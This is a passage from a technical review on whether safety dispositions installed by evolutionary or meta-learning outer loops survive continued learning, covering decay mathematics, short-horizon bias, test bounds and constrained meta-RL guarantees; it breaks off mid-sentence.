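# Safety dispositions installed by evolutionary and outer-loop training: do they last in learners that keep learning?

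## Two learning loops and what counts as a safety prior

Most machines that learn start with something already built in. A robot learning its way around a new building, for example, begins with a neural network whose connection strengths, or weights, already have particular values, and with a rule for changing them. Engineers can choose that starting point by hand or leave it to a slow search, called the *outer loop*, which runs many complete learning processes, scores each one and adjusts what the next learners start with. The *inner learner* is the system that then learns from its own experience, and a *lifetime* is one complete run of it, from its inherited start to the end of its learning. The outer loop can be simulated evolution, which keeps and mutates the learners that score best, or *meta-learning*, which trains across many tasks so that a later learner picks up new ones faster.

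An outer loop can install caution as well as speed. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, so it ordinarily learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. If harm lowers the outer loop's score, the search will favour learners that avoid harm from their first step. A disposition of this kind, present before the inner learner has learned anything, is a *safety prior*. The inner learner then keeps learning, and its experience may erode the disposition or take the learner into surroundings where the disposition no longer prevents harm.

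### A robot among hazard zones

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020) studies a nearly minimal version of the problem. A simulated robot starts in the middle of a flat area with four hazard zones and has to reach one of four goals. It senses its own position and, through eight range-finders, how near the hazards are, but it can't sense the goal. At each step it receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the goal, with a further penalty of 10 if it is in a hazard zone. No fixed behaviour can reach all four goals, so the robot must learn its destination again in each lifetime. It explores by adding random noise to its movements, which causes accidents near hazard zones.

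The outer loop evolves a population of 480 such robots. Each inherits starting weights, an amount of exploratory noise, a learning rate and a small second network that lifetime learning cannot alter. For each goal in turn, a robot gathers 2,000 steps of experience, updates its weights and makes one last run without noise. Its fitness is the reward from the last run minus the penalties it collected while exploring. The program then discards the learned weights, and the fittest tenth of the population pass on only what they inherited, slightly mutated.

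In this small world, robots with random starting weights averaged 75.9 violations (steps inside a hazard zone) while adapting to a goal, and the evolved robots averaged 0.05. But each robot made only one update, after about 40 exploratory runs, so the count mostly reflects behaviour from before the robot had learned anything. The result is good evidence that evolution installed a safety prior, but it provides almost no evidence about how long such a prior lasts.

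### The problem as a formula

The outer loop's task, for this robot and for most of the systems that resemble it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H-1}G(\tau_k)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}C(\tau_k)\right],\qquad \phi_k=f_\theta(\tau_0,\dots,\tau_{k-1}).$$

$\theta$ stands for everything the learner inherits. $M$ is a task, such as one goal position among the hazards, $p$ is the distribution of tasks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and chance. A lifetime consists of $H$ episodes, and $\tau_k$ is the record of episode $k$. The inner learning algorithm $f_\theta$ turns all experience so far into the adapted parameters $\phi_k$, which determine how the robot behaves in episode $k$. $G$ is the total reward of an episode, $C$ is the number of violations in it, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each violation. $K$ is the first episode whose reward counts, so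 the learner can explore freely before then.

The reward sum in the formula is the standard meta-reinforcement learning objective described in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023). The second sum adds a penalty for harm, and it starts at a different episode. In the hazard-zone experiment, only the last run earns reward, but violations count from the beginning, with $\lambda$ set to 10. If the penalty sum also started at $K$, a robot could enter every hazard zone while exploring and receive no penalty.

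Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because, as Grbic and Risi point out, too small a penalty lets the agent learn unsafe actions, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. An alternative is to replace the penalty with a limit. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, maximize average reward subject to a ceiling on average cost, which they impose on both the outer loop and each update the inner learner makes.

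Evolution attacks the formula by trial. It runs whole lifetimes, reads off the scores and breeds from the winners, without needing to know how a change in $\theta$ produced a change in the score. Gradient-based meta-learning calculates exactly that. The historical example is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced as a way to train starting weights. For each task $i$, with a loss $L_i$ that is low when performance is good, the inner learner takes a step of size $\alpha$ down the slope of the loss,

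$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),$$

and the outer loop then changes $\theta$ so as to reduce the sum of the losses $L_i(\theta_i')$, measured after the step. Since $\theta_i'$ already contains a gradient, the outer loop has to take a gradient through a gradient.

Each inner step adds to that calculation, which is why MAML simulates short lifetimes. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) compared evolution and MAML on the same problems. The Baldwin effect is the biological idea that traits ancestors had to learn can become inborn through selection. MAML used less data in simple cases. Evolution could set things that have no gradient, such as discrete settings of the learning algorithm, and it allowed effectively any number of inner steps. The number of inner steps that the outer loop simulates and scores is its *horizon*. The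 horizon matters for a safety prior because nothing in the formula rewards a disposition for surviving beyond it.

### Four carriers

What lifetime learning can do to an inherited disposition depends on its *carrier*, the part of the learner that holds it.

Safety priors stored in the starting weights are the most exposed to later learning. If the robot's tendency to veer away from hazards sits in the same weights that it adjusts to find its goal, each adjustment may rewrite that tendency, even if the new task has nothing to do with hazards. Engineers can penalize changes to weights that mattered earlier, a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). But Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) observe in *SafeAdapt* that the penalty is soft, so a strong enough reward overrides it.

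A second possibility is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes internally and adds to the reward from its task. The inherited robot might, for example, lose a point whenever a range-finder reads below some distance. Learning cannot change this penalty while the module that computes it stays fixed, but a larger task reward can outweigh it. The robot would still gain by losing one point to reach a goal worth five. A penalty can also be included in training and have no effect. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated running robot under a speed limit and compared two ways of penalizing violations. Subtracting the violation cost from the reward brought the average total cost down to 393. When they instead added it to the training loss with the same coefficient, the total cost was 6,423,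 and the reported scores matched those of the same method without a penalty to the last digit. They suggest that the other terms in the loss were much larger than the penalty, but the exact match makes it more likely that the penalty never influenced the weights.

A *reflex* is an inherited module that acts directly on behaviour and that lifetime learning cannot change. The second network in Grbic and Risi's robot is a reflex. For each direction of movement, it produces a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and a movement of its own, and the robot executes $s$ times the learned movement plus $(1-s)$ times the reflex movement. Learning can get around the reflex only by making the learned movement stronger or by leading the robot into places where the reflex does not respond. But a reflex can also hide decay in the learned policy. Anisimov and colleagues raise this problem with shields, which are hand-built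 filters that replace unsafe actions just before they are executed. The agent stays safe, but its own policy may have lost the ability to act safely. For the same reason, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends logging proposed actions separately from executed ones. When Grbic and Risi switched off the evolved reflex, violations rose from 0.05 to 8.6.

The last carrier is a *plasticity rule*, an inherited rule for how connections change with activity. The classic example is the Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. An outer loop could in principle find a rule under which one near miss produces an aversion that forms quickly and fades slowly. Lifetime learning operates through the rule and so cannot change it. But learning can get around this carrier too, because the connections also depend on experience,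 and an unlucky or unusual run of experience may make them unsafe even when the rule is sound.

All of this assumes that nothing the agent does can change the protected module. An agent with write access to its own code could rewrite any of the four.

### Learning that leaves the weights alone

A network can learn without changing its weights. In RL², which Beck and colleagues describe, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, which feeds its activity at each step into the next. The network stores everything it learns about a new task in that activity. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the inner learning algorithm runs in the network's activations and can continue after the weights are frozen. In newer systems that use in-context reinforcement learning, the agent instead reads the history of its own actions, rewards and costs as input. *Algorithm Distillation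 for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the task and the weights are fixed, any adaptation must come from that growing context.

Learning in context cannot overwrite a safety prior held in weights. The same weights may still produce safe behaviour on a short history and unsafe behaviour on a long one, but clearing the history restores the original disposition. When learning changes the weights themselves, the original disposition can be restored this way only if someone has kept a copy of the earlier weights.

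Some recent systems keep updating part of their weights during use. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) lists three places where a deployed robot can store recent experience: a single summary vector, the raw history, and temporary weights that the robot writes by gradient descent during use and then discards. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) uses the third option in real two-armed assembly robots. Most of the network's weights are "slow" and stay fixed during use, while a small set of "fast" weights changes at every timestep and returns to its inherited values at the start of each run. The outer loop finds those values by taking gradients of gradients, so the design descends from MAML. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) prepared a language model of 3 billion parameters in much the same way, so that it keeps training on a text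 as it reads. They let only part of the last quarter of the network change, and added a static layer beside each changing one to protect what the model had already learned. They were concerned about lost knowledge and measured prediction error. Whether the arrangement would protect a safety prior equally well is untested.

### Three ways to fail

An agent can become harmful after further learning for quite different reasons, which call for different remedies. The clearest examples come from policies trained in the ordinary way, without an outer loop, so they show what each failure looks like but not how often it occurs with inherited priors.

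Training may never have installed the safety prior. Coursey and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run under a speed limit while it lost and regained limbs. Ordinary reinforcement learning with EWC forgot almost nothing when old conditions returned (0.008 on a normalized scale), yet its average cost from speeding was 11,062, higher than the 9,181 of the same learner without EWC. EWC preserved what the learner had already learned, which did not include keeping to the limit. A variant that gave extra protection to weights associated with low-cost behaviour did no better, at 11,208. When the researchers subtracted violations from the reward, the cost fell to 312.

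Alternatively, training may have installed the prior and later learning overwritten it. Anisimov and colleagues used Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained a policy that was safe on every trip, then trained it further, without constraints, on a lake with holes in different places. When they returned it to the first lake, only 10% of its trips were safe, averaged over ten training runs. With EWC, 60% were safe.

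The third possibility is that the disposition survives intact but generalizes wrongly. In the same study, an agent was trained to collect good apples, which earned one point each, and to avoid poisoned ones, which lost it a point. The apples were then moved and the policy was tested without further training, so it could not have changed. It scored −0.04, while policies that had adapted to the new layout reached 0.96. The study does not report violations for this test, but the agent collected every good apple, and the gap of exactly one point matches the penalty for one poisoned apple. Most likely, the policy had learned a route that was safe in the old layout and kept following it when the new layout put a poisoned apple in the way.

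### What "reliably" has to specify

The claim that a safety prior reliably persists has no definite meaning unless it specifies which violations and tasks it covers, how much further learning it allows, and what failure rate counts as reliable.

How a violation is defined can reverse the conclusion about whether safety lasted, even when both definitions are reasonable. After further training, the Frozen Lake policy still chose a safe move in 88% of the squares where an unsafe one was available. But it made just 10% of its trips safely, because an unsafe move in one square on its usual path is enough to make the whole trip unsafe.

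The amount of further learning varies just as widely. Grbic and Risi's robots made one update, while Coursey and colleagues let their ant learn for a million timesteps under each condition before changing its body again. Results apply primarily to tasks from the distribution $p$ that the outer loop sampled. Beck and colleagues warn that generalizing to tasks outside $p$ is hard for RL² in particular, whereas MAML can still learn such tasks under some conditions because its inner learner is an ordinary gradient method.

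Published guarantees differ most in how they treat the failure rate. The usual framework, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the *expected* cost of an episode. A robot that has a clean record in 99 episodes and spends 100 steps in a hazard zone in the next one satisfies a limit of one violation per episode. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) rejects that standard and uses the probability that the agent never enters the unsafe region, given its current beliefs about which task it faces. This is closer to what most people mean by safe, but it is a severe standard for a learner that never stops. At an independent risk of one in a thousand per episode, the chance of a clean record is about 37% over a thousand episodes and keeps falling towards zero as episodes accumulate. The paper also gives a version for episodes that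 have a small, fixed chance of ending at each step, which uses the probability of no violation before the episode ends. In practice, some such limit is unavoidable. A usable claim would then be that, after a given number of further updates and on tasks from a given distribution, the robot enters a hazard zone in at most one episode in ten thousand.

Even that needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, because a robot that stands still violates nothing. Coursey and colleagues also compared learners on robot-arm tasks with a coffee mug in the way. The learner with the lowest total cost completed about 1% of its tasks. The one they judged the best compromise between success, forgetting and safety completed 14%. Constrained Policy Optimization completed 85%, but its cost was almost three times that of the compromise.

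Safety *after* learning concerns the learner's final behaviour, while safety *during* learning concerns every step on the way there. An agent can have either without the other. In its simplest form, MAML uses one episode to compute the update and scores only the next, so it doesn't penalise unsafe behaviour in the first. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the expected safety cost of each adaptation episode to stay within a limit. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) accepts violations while the outer loop runs in a simulator, but not once the learner is exploring the real world.

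The learning period is the harder test of a safety prior, because the prior exists to cover the time before experience has taught the agent anything. In the coffee-mug tasks, violations under Constrained Policy Optimization jumped when the arm switched from turning a faucet to pressing a button, even though the rule about spilling never changed. The learner brought violations back down, but they jumped again when the button task returned later in the sequence.

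## What mathematics says about how long an inherited disposition lasts

A single weight is enough to show how quickly further learning can erase what a learner inherits. Suppose an outer loop has set a weight $\theta$ to a safe value $s$, and the learner then meets a task that it performs best when the weight has some other value $t$. The simplest loss that describes this situation is a quadratic one,

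$$L(\theta)=\frac{\lambda}{2}(\theta-t)^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the task pulls on the weight (it has nothing to do with the penalty for violations that had the same letter earlier). The slope of the loss is $\lambda(\theta-t)$, so a gradient step of size $\alpha$ moves the weight from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha\lambda(\theta-t)$ and multiplies its distance from $t$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$. After $k$ steps,

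$$\theta_k=t+(1-\alpha\lambda)^k(s-t).$$

After $k$ steps, all that remains of the inheritance is a fraction $(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$ of the initial gap between the weight and $t$. With $\alpha\lambda=0.01$, that is about 53% after 64 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The gap halves every 69 steps whatever its size, so doubling the initial gap delays the weight's arrival at any given point by only 69 steps. An outer loop therefore gains little by making the learner more cautious at birth.

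If the task exerts no pull ($\lambda=0$), the weight stays at $s$ permanently. In a network with many weights, each direction of change has its own $\lambda$, so a disposition can survive a lot of learning if it depends on directions that the new task doesn't affect. But real learners estimate the slope from small samples of experience, so their estimates contain errors. If these errors average to zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the weight typically drifts about $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{k}$ from $s$ after $k$ steps, and without any pull nothing brings it back.

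### Standing penalties and fixed gates

An intrinsic reward behaves differently, because it keeps acting for as long as the learner learns. In the one-weight model it is a standing penalty $(\mu/2)(\theta-s)^2$, added to the task's loss. The weight comes to rest where the two slopes cancel:

$$\lambda(\theta-t)+\mu(\theta-s)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta^{*}=\frac{\lambda t+\mu s}{\lambda+\mu}.$$

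With $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.25$, the weight settles at $0.8t+0.2s$, a compromise between $t$ and $s$. Further training on the same task does not move it from there as long as the reward remains in place.

The compromise may still be unsafe. If the robot behaves safely only while its weight is nearer to $s$ than to $t$, then it is unsafe at $0.8t+0.2s$, and $\mu$ has to exceed $\lambda$ to keep it safe. A new task that makes $\lambda$ ten times as large reduces the share of $s$ from 20% to 2.4%.

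In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) built a meta-learning method around this kind of penalty. They penalized the inner learner in proportion to its squared distance from the starting weights, and derived how much its final weights depend on the starting ones. For a single weight, their formula reduces to $\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$, which is 20% in the example. Their goal was accurate image recognition from few examples, but the algebra is the same when the starting weights hold a safety prior.

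A fixed gate on actions enforces its limit exactly. Let $\theta$ be the speed that the robot proposes, and let an inherited module cap the executed speed at $c$. The robot then moves at $\min(\theta,c)$, which never exceeds $c$, regardless of the number of learning steps or the strength of the pull. The proposed speed may still reach $t$, which is the hidden decay described earlier. Grbic and Risi's blended reflex has no such cap. If it gives the learned movement a tenth of the weight, a learned movement ten times as large has its full original effect, unless something else limits its size.

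### The Bayesian parallel

Bayesian learners, which start from a prior belief and revise it as evidence arrives, show the same contrast. A prior "worth 50 observations" means that the learner treats its inherited estimate $s$ as the average of 50 measurements it never made. After $n$ real measurements with average $\bar{x}$, its estimate is

$$\frac{50\,s+n\,\bar{x}}{50+n}.$$

The inherited value has half the weight after 50 observations and 5% after 950. Statisticians call this the washing out of the prior.

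The formula is the earlier resting point with $\mu=50$ and $\lambda=n$. A standing penalty produces a lasting compromise only if the task's pull stays constant as experience accumulates, as it does when the learner averages its loss over everything it has seen. If the learner adds up the losses instead, every observation increases $\lambda$, and the penalty gradually loses its influence, like any other finite prior. It still fades far more slowly than a bare starting weight. After 1,000 observations the prior has 4.8% of the weight, while after 1,000 gradient steps only 0.004% of the gap remains.

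A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. A robot that assigns zero probability to "this ledge will hold me" will never step onto the ledge, no matter what it observes. Like the gate, such a prior cannot wear away. Learning cannot correct it either, so if the outer loop ruled out the wrong thing, the learner keeps the mistake for life. Making a disposition permanent therefore prevents overwriting but does not reduce the risk that the disposition generalizes wrongly.

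### What a quadratic leaves out

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, defend the quadratic as a good proxy for network training, even though deep networks do not have quadratic losses. They point out that methods built on quadratic approximations can train networks in orders of magnitude fewer steps, so the approximation must capture much of what makes training slow. This is a stronger reason to trust the quadratic about training speed than about which of a network's dispositions will survive.

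The quadratic's most important omission is that a real loss can have several valleys. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-weight example with two, $\ell(w)=(w-4)(w-3)w^2$. Its low points are at $w=0$ and about 3.57, with a ridge between them at about 1.68. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, a weight that starts at 1.6 moves to 0, one that starts at 1.8 moves to 3.57, and both are still there a million steps later. The quadratic underestimates how long an inherited disposition can last here, because the inherited weight determines which valley the learner ends up in, and further training on the same task never moves it to the other.

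The loss could also be more abrupt than this account suggests. Metz and colleagues started the weight at −1.2 and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With little momentum the weight settled in the first valley, and with slightly more it escaped to the second. With more still, it swung between the two before settling in one of them. They then trained a small neural network for 40 steps, varying only the learning rate (the step size), between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began alike but produced drastically different networks. If a safety prior depended on which valley the network reached, a 1% change in the learning rate could determine whether it survived. Metz and colleagues did not observe this, since they tracked weights and losses rather than safety priors.

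The formula $(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$ is therefore best read as a local rate of decay under a steady pull. It shows which quantities matter, but engineers cannot use it to predict when a particular robot will become unsafe.

### Why a longer horizon doesn't simply fix this

The obvious remedy is to have the outer loop simulate longer lifetimes, so that it penalizes dispositions that fade. But the same decay weakens the signal that the outer loop would need. Suppose it scores the learner by some function $J$ of its weight after $H$ steps. By the chain rule,

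$$\frac{dJ}{ds}=(1-\alpha\lambda)^{H}\,J'(\theta_H).$$

With a horizon of 64 steps, a change in the starting weight has shrunk to 53% of its original size by the time it reaches the score, and with 1,000 steps it has shrunk to 0.004%. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the same effect in MAML, where the dependence on the starting weights "shrinks and vanishes" as the number of inner steps grows. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) encountered it in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, where they tuned a network's pretraining to improve the results of later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). If fine-tuning runs until it converges, the gradient with respect to the pretrained weights may be exactly zero. They write that this can be avoided by tying the final weights to the initial ones or by stopping before convergence, and they chose to stop early.

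These remedies differ greatly for a safety prior. Stopping early restores the signal by going back to short lifetimes, so it provides no information about long ones. A tie changes the learner and must stay in place after the outer loop ends. In the one-weight example, the tie keeps the signal from falling below 20%.

When the objective counts violations from the first step, as the one in the previous section does, most of the signal about the starting weight still comes from early steps. If violations at every step are equally sensitive to the weight at that step, the first 100 steps supply 63% of the signal that an endless lifetime would provide, and the first 459 supply 99%. An outer loop with a horizon of a million steps would therefore select the starting weight almost entirely for its effect on the first few hundred. That selection would be correct, because the starting weight has almost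 no effect later. To influence late behaviour, the outer loop has to act through a carrier whose influence lasts.

Evolution needs no gradients, but it faces the same shrinkage. Two siblings whose starting weights differ by 1 differ by only 0.00004 after 1,000 steps, and selection has to pick out that difference from all the chance events of two lifetimes. Evolution has an advantage where the loss has several valleys. At $w=1.6$ the outer gradient after long training is practically zero, although a start at 1.8 would lead to a different valley. A mutation can cross the ridge between the valleys, and the difference then shows up in the score. Near the ridge, gradients fail in the opposite way, by becoming too large. The loss curves downwards there, so $\lambda$ is negative and $1-\alpha\lambda$ is greater than 1. A factor of 1.01 per step multiplies a small initial difference by about 21,000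 over 1,000 steps. Metz and colleagues show that the outer gradient can grow exponentially in this way, which is why many designers cut the calculation off after a small number of steps.

### Short-horizon bias

An outer loop that scores only the first part of a lifetime tends to favour settings that do well early and badly later, an effect that Wu and colleagues named *short-horizon bias*. They studied an outer loop that sets the learning rate and momentum of ordinary training. Their toy problem is a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights, steeply curved in some directions and nearly flat in others, and the learner sees only a noisy version of the slope. A greedy schedule, which chose the settings at each step to minimize the expected loss one step ahead, ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached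 4.25.

The greedy schedule fails because noise makes the weights jitter in the steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces this jitter and immediately lowers the loss, but the learner then barely moves in the flat directions, where most of the long-run improvement lies. In this setting, the failure requires both noise and a mix of steep and flat directions. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that, without momentum, greedy learning rates are optimal when all directions have the same curvature and noise.

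They found the same bias in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. An outer loop fitted learning-rate schedules to horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The 100-step schedule lowered the rate much too fast, and after 20,000 steps its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the 20,000-step schedule. The gap in classification errors was smaller. They report that outer loops with horizons of around 100 steps, which were typical at the time, produced learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude.

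None of this work measured safety. In the one-weight model, persistence depends on the learning rate through the product $\alpha\lambda$. If a short-sighted outer loop chooses a rate 100 times too small, about 90% of an inherited disposition remains after 1,000 steps, instead of 0.004%. The disposition then appears durable only because the learner has hardly learned. The model suggests that an engineer who later raised the rate to make the robot useful would bring back the fast decay.

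### When the bias matters

Wu and colleagues exempt few-shot learning, in which the learner gets only a few examples and its lifetime in use is as short as the one the outer loop simulated. The exemption does not cover learners that keep learning beyond that simulated lifetime. Later research has complicated the rest of their account.

A short horizon can mislead the outer loop even without noise when the loop controls something other than the learning rate. In *Less is More*, Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) study an outer loop that decides how much a learner trains on each of two data sources. One source pulls a single weight towards 0, the right answer, and the other pulls it towards 1. If the weight starts far below zero, the second source pulls harder and brings the weight closer to 0 in the next step. An outer loop with a one-step horizon therefore shifts training towards the wrong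 source until the right one has no influence. A longer horizon fixes this. For a fixed budget of $N$ inner steps, and under convexity assumptions that deep networks do not meet, they prove that the best horizon grows as $\log N$ without noise and as $\sqrt{N\log N}$ with it. In a small image-classification test, moderate horizons did best, and very long ones did worse because they left time for too few outer updates.

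Memory inside the optimizer can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (Pepa, Marashli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact noise-free example with three weights, in which the optimizer corrects each step using the direction of the last one. The choice that gave a much lower loss after one step (0.14 against 0.99) led to a loss about 4.2 times higher after two steps.

An evolutionary outer loop avoids truncated gradients but can still have a short horizon if it selects in the middle of a lifetime. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and the program periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on simulated robots, with selection every million steps, against a random search that used equally many learners and no selection.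 On a two-legged walker, selection led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps it had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. By then selection had fallen behind on four of the five robots. Part of the cause was the one that Wu and colleagues describe, since lower learning rates bring quick gains. But on some robots selection fell behind even when all the learners kept identical fixed settings, because repeated copying had made the population too uniform. The walker's score rose to 9,545 when the population combined groups that underwent selection at different intervals, from one million to 50 million steps.

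The error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) found that the best peak learning rate for pretraining language models falls as training gets longer. For a model with 50 million parameters, it dropped from 0.00154 for a run of 25 billion tokens (word fragments) to 0.000214 for one of 400 billion. Tuning on short runs would therefore select a rate that is too large. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls the decline a robust finding. The difference is most likely due to how the short runs end. Bjorck and colleagues lowered the learning rate over the course of every run, on a schedule fitted to its length, so even the short runs had reduced their jitter before the final measurement. Wu and colleagues saw a hint of this in their toy problem, where 50 extra steps with a falling learning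 rate made higher initial rates look better. A safety prior tuned on short lifetimes could therefore meet an inner learner that is too slow or too fast, depending on whether the learning rate was lowered before the end of those lifetimes, a detail that seems unrelated to safety.

The bias may also be small in practice. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) shortened some training problems enough to use a full horizon. On images of clothing, this made almost no difference compared with the same method on a short horizon, though on three small regression datasets it cut the average error by 38% to 53%. They speculate that loss surfaces for such image data are complicated enough that training gets stuck in similar places with either horizon. Observing short runs for longer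 does not reliably help. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), which uses short runs to choose how gradually a long run should raise its learning rate at the start, found no steady improvement from doing so.

Where the bias matters, it is hard to remove. In a toy task from *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (2021), gradients calculated over 1 or 10 steps did not lead to the solution because they had the wrong sign, while gradients calculated over 100 steps moved the parameter the right way. The paper also presents an estimator that avoids this bias while working in short segments. For reinforcement learning, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, compared truncated gradients with evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient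 from random perturbations. Corrections that led to better solutions also made the gradients noisier, and no method was good enough to train complex inherited components over long lifetimes. Researchers who train learned optimizers have since worked on longer horizons, and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) points out that restarting every inner problem from scratch concentrates training on early steps.

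### What clean tests can establish

Since the theory cannot predict how long a disposition will last in a deep network, someone has to test it. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent lifetimes and sees no failure in any of them. If the true failure rate per lifetime were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every $p$ for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves

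$$p\;\le\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred clean lifetimes bound the failure rate at about 1%. The previous section's example of a usable claim was that, after a given number of updates, a violation occurs in at most one episode in 10,000. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 clean lifetimes. In each one, the tester trains the learner for that number of updates and then observes an episode. A single failure among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 4.7 in 30,000.

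The lifetimes have to be independent. Thirty thousand episodes from one robot share a single learning history and may all be safe for the same lucky reason. 30,000 lifetimes that begin from one set of evolved weights support a claim about those weights, but not about the method that evolved them. To test the method, the tester would have to repeat the outer loop, and even ten clean repetitions would be consistent with a method that fails 26% of the time.

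The bound also applies only to lifetimes as long as the tested ones. For the weight with $\alpha\lambda=0.01$, if we again assume that the robot is safe while its weight is nearer to $s$ than to $t$, every 64-step test will be clean, but every robot will be unsafe from the 69th step onwards.

Finally, the tester has sampled tasks from one distribution. If 1% of the tasks the robot meets in use come from outside that distribution, and it fails on all of them, its failure rate is at least 1%, no matter how many lifetimes without a failure the tester has recorded.

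## Proofs and tests for agents meta-trained under explicit safety constraints

Unlike a test, a proof can cover agent lifetimes that nobody has run, provided its assumptions hold. Several groups have worked towards such proofs for agents meta-trained under an explicit limit on harm. They represent harm as a number assigned at every step, which gives "safe" an exact meaning, though a weaker one than its everyday meaning.

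### What safe exploration requires

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the framework described earlier that limits only expected harm, describes a task $M$ by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, a reward and a safety score. When the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it receives a safety score $c(s_t,a_t)$ between −1 and 1, and low scores stand for harm. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy $\pi$ is *feasible* on the task if its expected total score is not negative:

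$$V_c^{M}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\ge 0.$$

Many papers write the same condition as a ceiling on expected cost.

An agent adapting to a new task runs a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. *Safe exploration* means that every policy is feasible on that task, including the first, which the agent must choose before it knows anything about the task.

### A library of policies and one fallback

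*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, by Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives the strongest guarantee of safe exploration for meta-trained agents. Their outer loop runs in a simulator and works as follows.

1. It samples tasks and keeps a smaller set that covers them. Two tasks count as neighbours if their rewards, safety scores, starting states and transition probabilities all differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The program repeatedly keeps the task with the most uncovered neighbours, until it has covered nearly the whole sample. If the sample is too small to vouch for the rest of the distribution, the program doubles it and starts again.
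2. For each task it has kept, it learns a near-optimal policy and records the reward and safety score that the policy should achieve.
3. It learns a single fallback policy $\pi_s$ that is feasible on all the tasks with a margin $\xi$, so that $V_c(\pi_s)\ge\xi$ on each.

On the new task, the agent picks the policy $\pi_l$ with the highest recorded reward as its candidate and runs the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l .$$

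At the start of each episode, the agent chooses the candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the fallback otherwise, then follows that policy until the episode ends. At first $\alpha=0$, so only the fallback runs. The agent compares the average reward and safety score with the recorded predictions. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the candidate and tries the next one. If they agree for long enough, it raises $\alpha$, which eventually comes close to 1.

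The first increase shows how this keeps every mixture feasible. If training errors are negligible and the fallback has a safety score of $v_s$, the agent raises $\alpha$ to

$$\alpha_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, total scores run from −10 to 10. A fallback with $v_s=1$ gives $\alpha_1=1/21$. Even if the candidate has the worst possible score, the mixture's expected score is $(20/21)\times 1-(1/21)\times 10\approx 0.48$, which is still feasible. But the agent then spends one episode in 21 on a maximally harmful policy. The definition of safe exploration permits this because it constrains the mixture's expected score, not the score of each episode.

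The safety prior here is in the fallback policy, which learning never alters. But the prior's influence is designed to fade, and once $\alpha$ is near 1, the agent's safety depends almost entirely on what it has measured on the new task.

### The price of the guarantee

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs is feasible and that it finds a near-optimal one after a number of samples of the order

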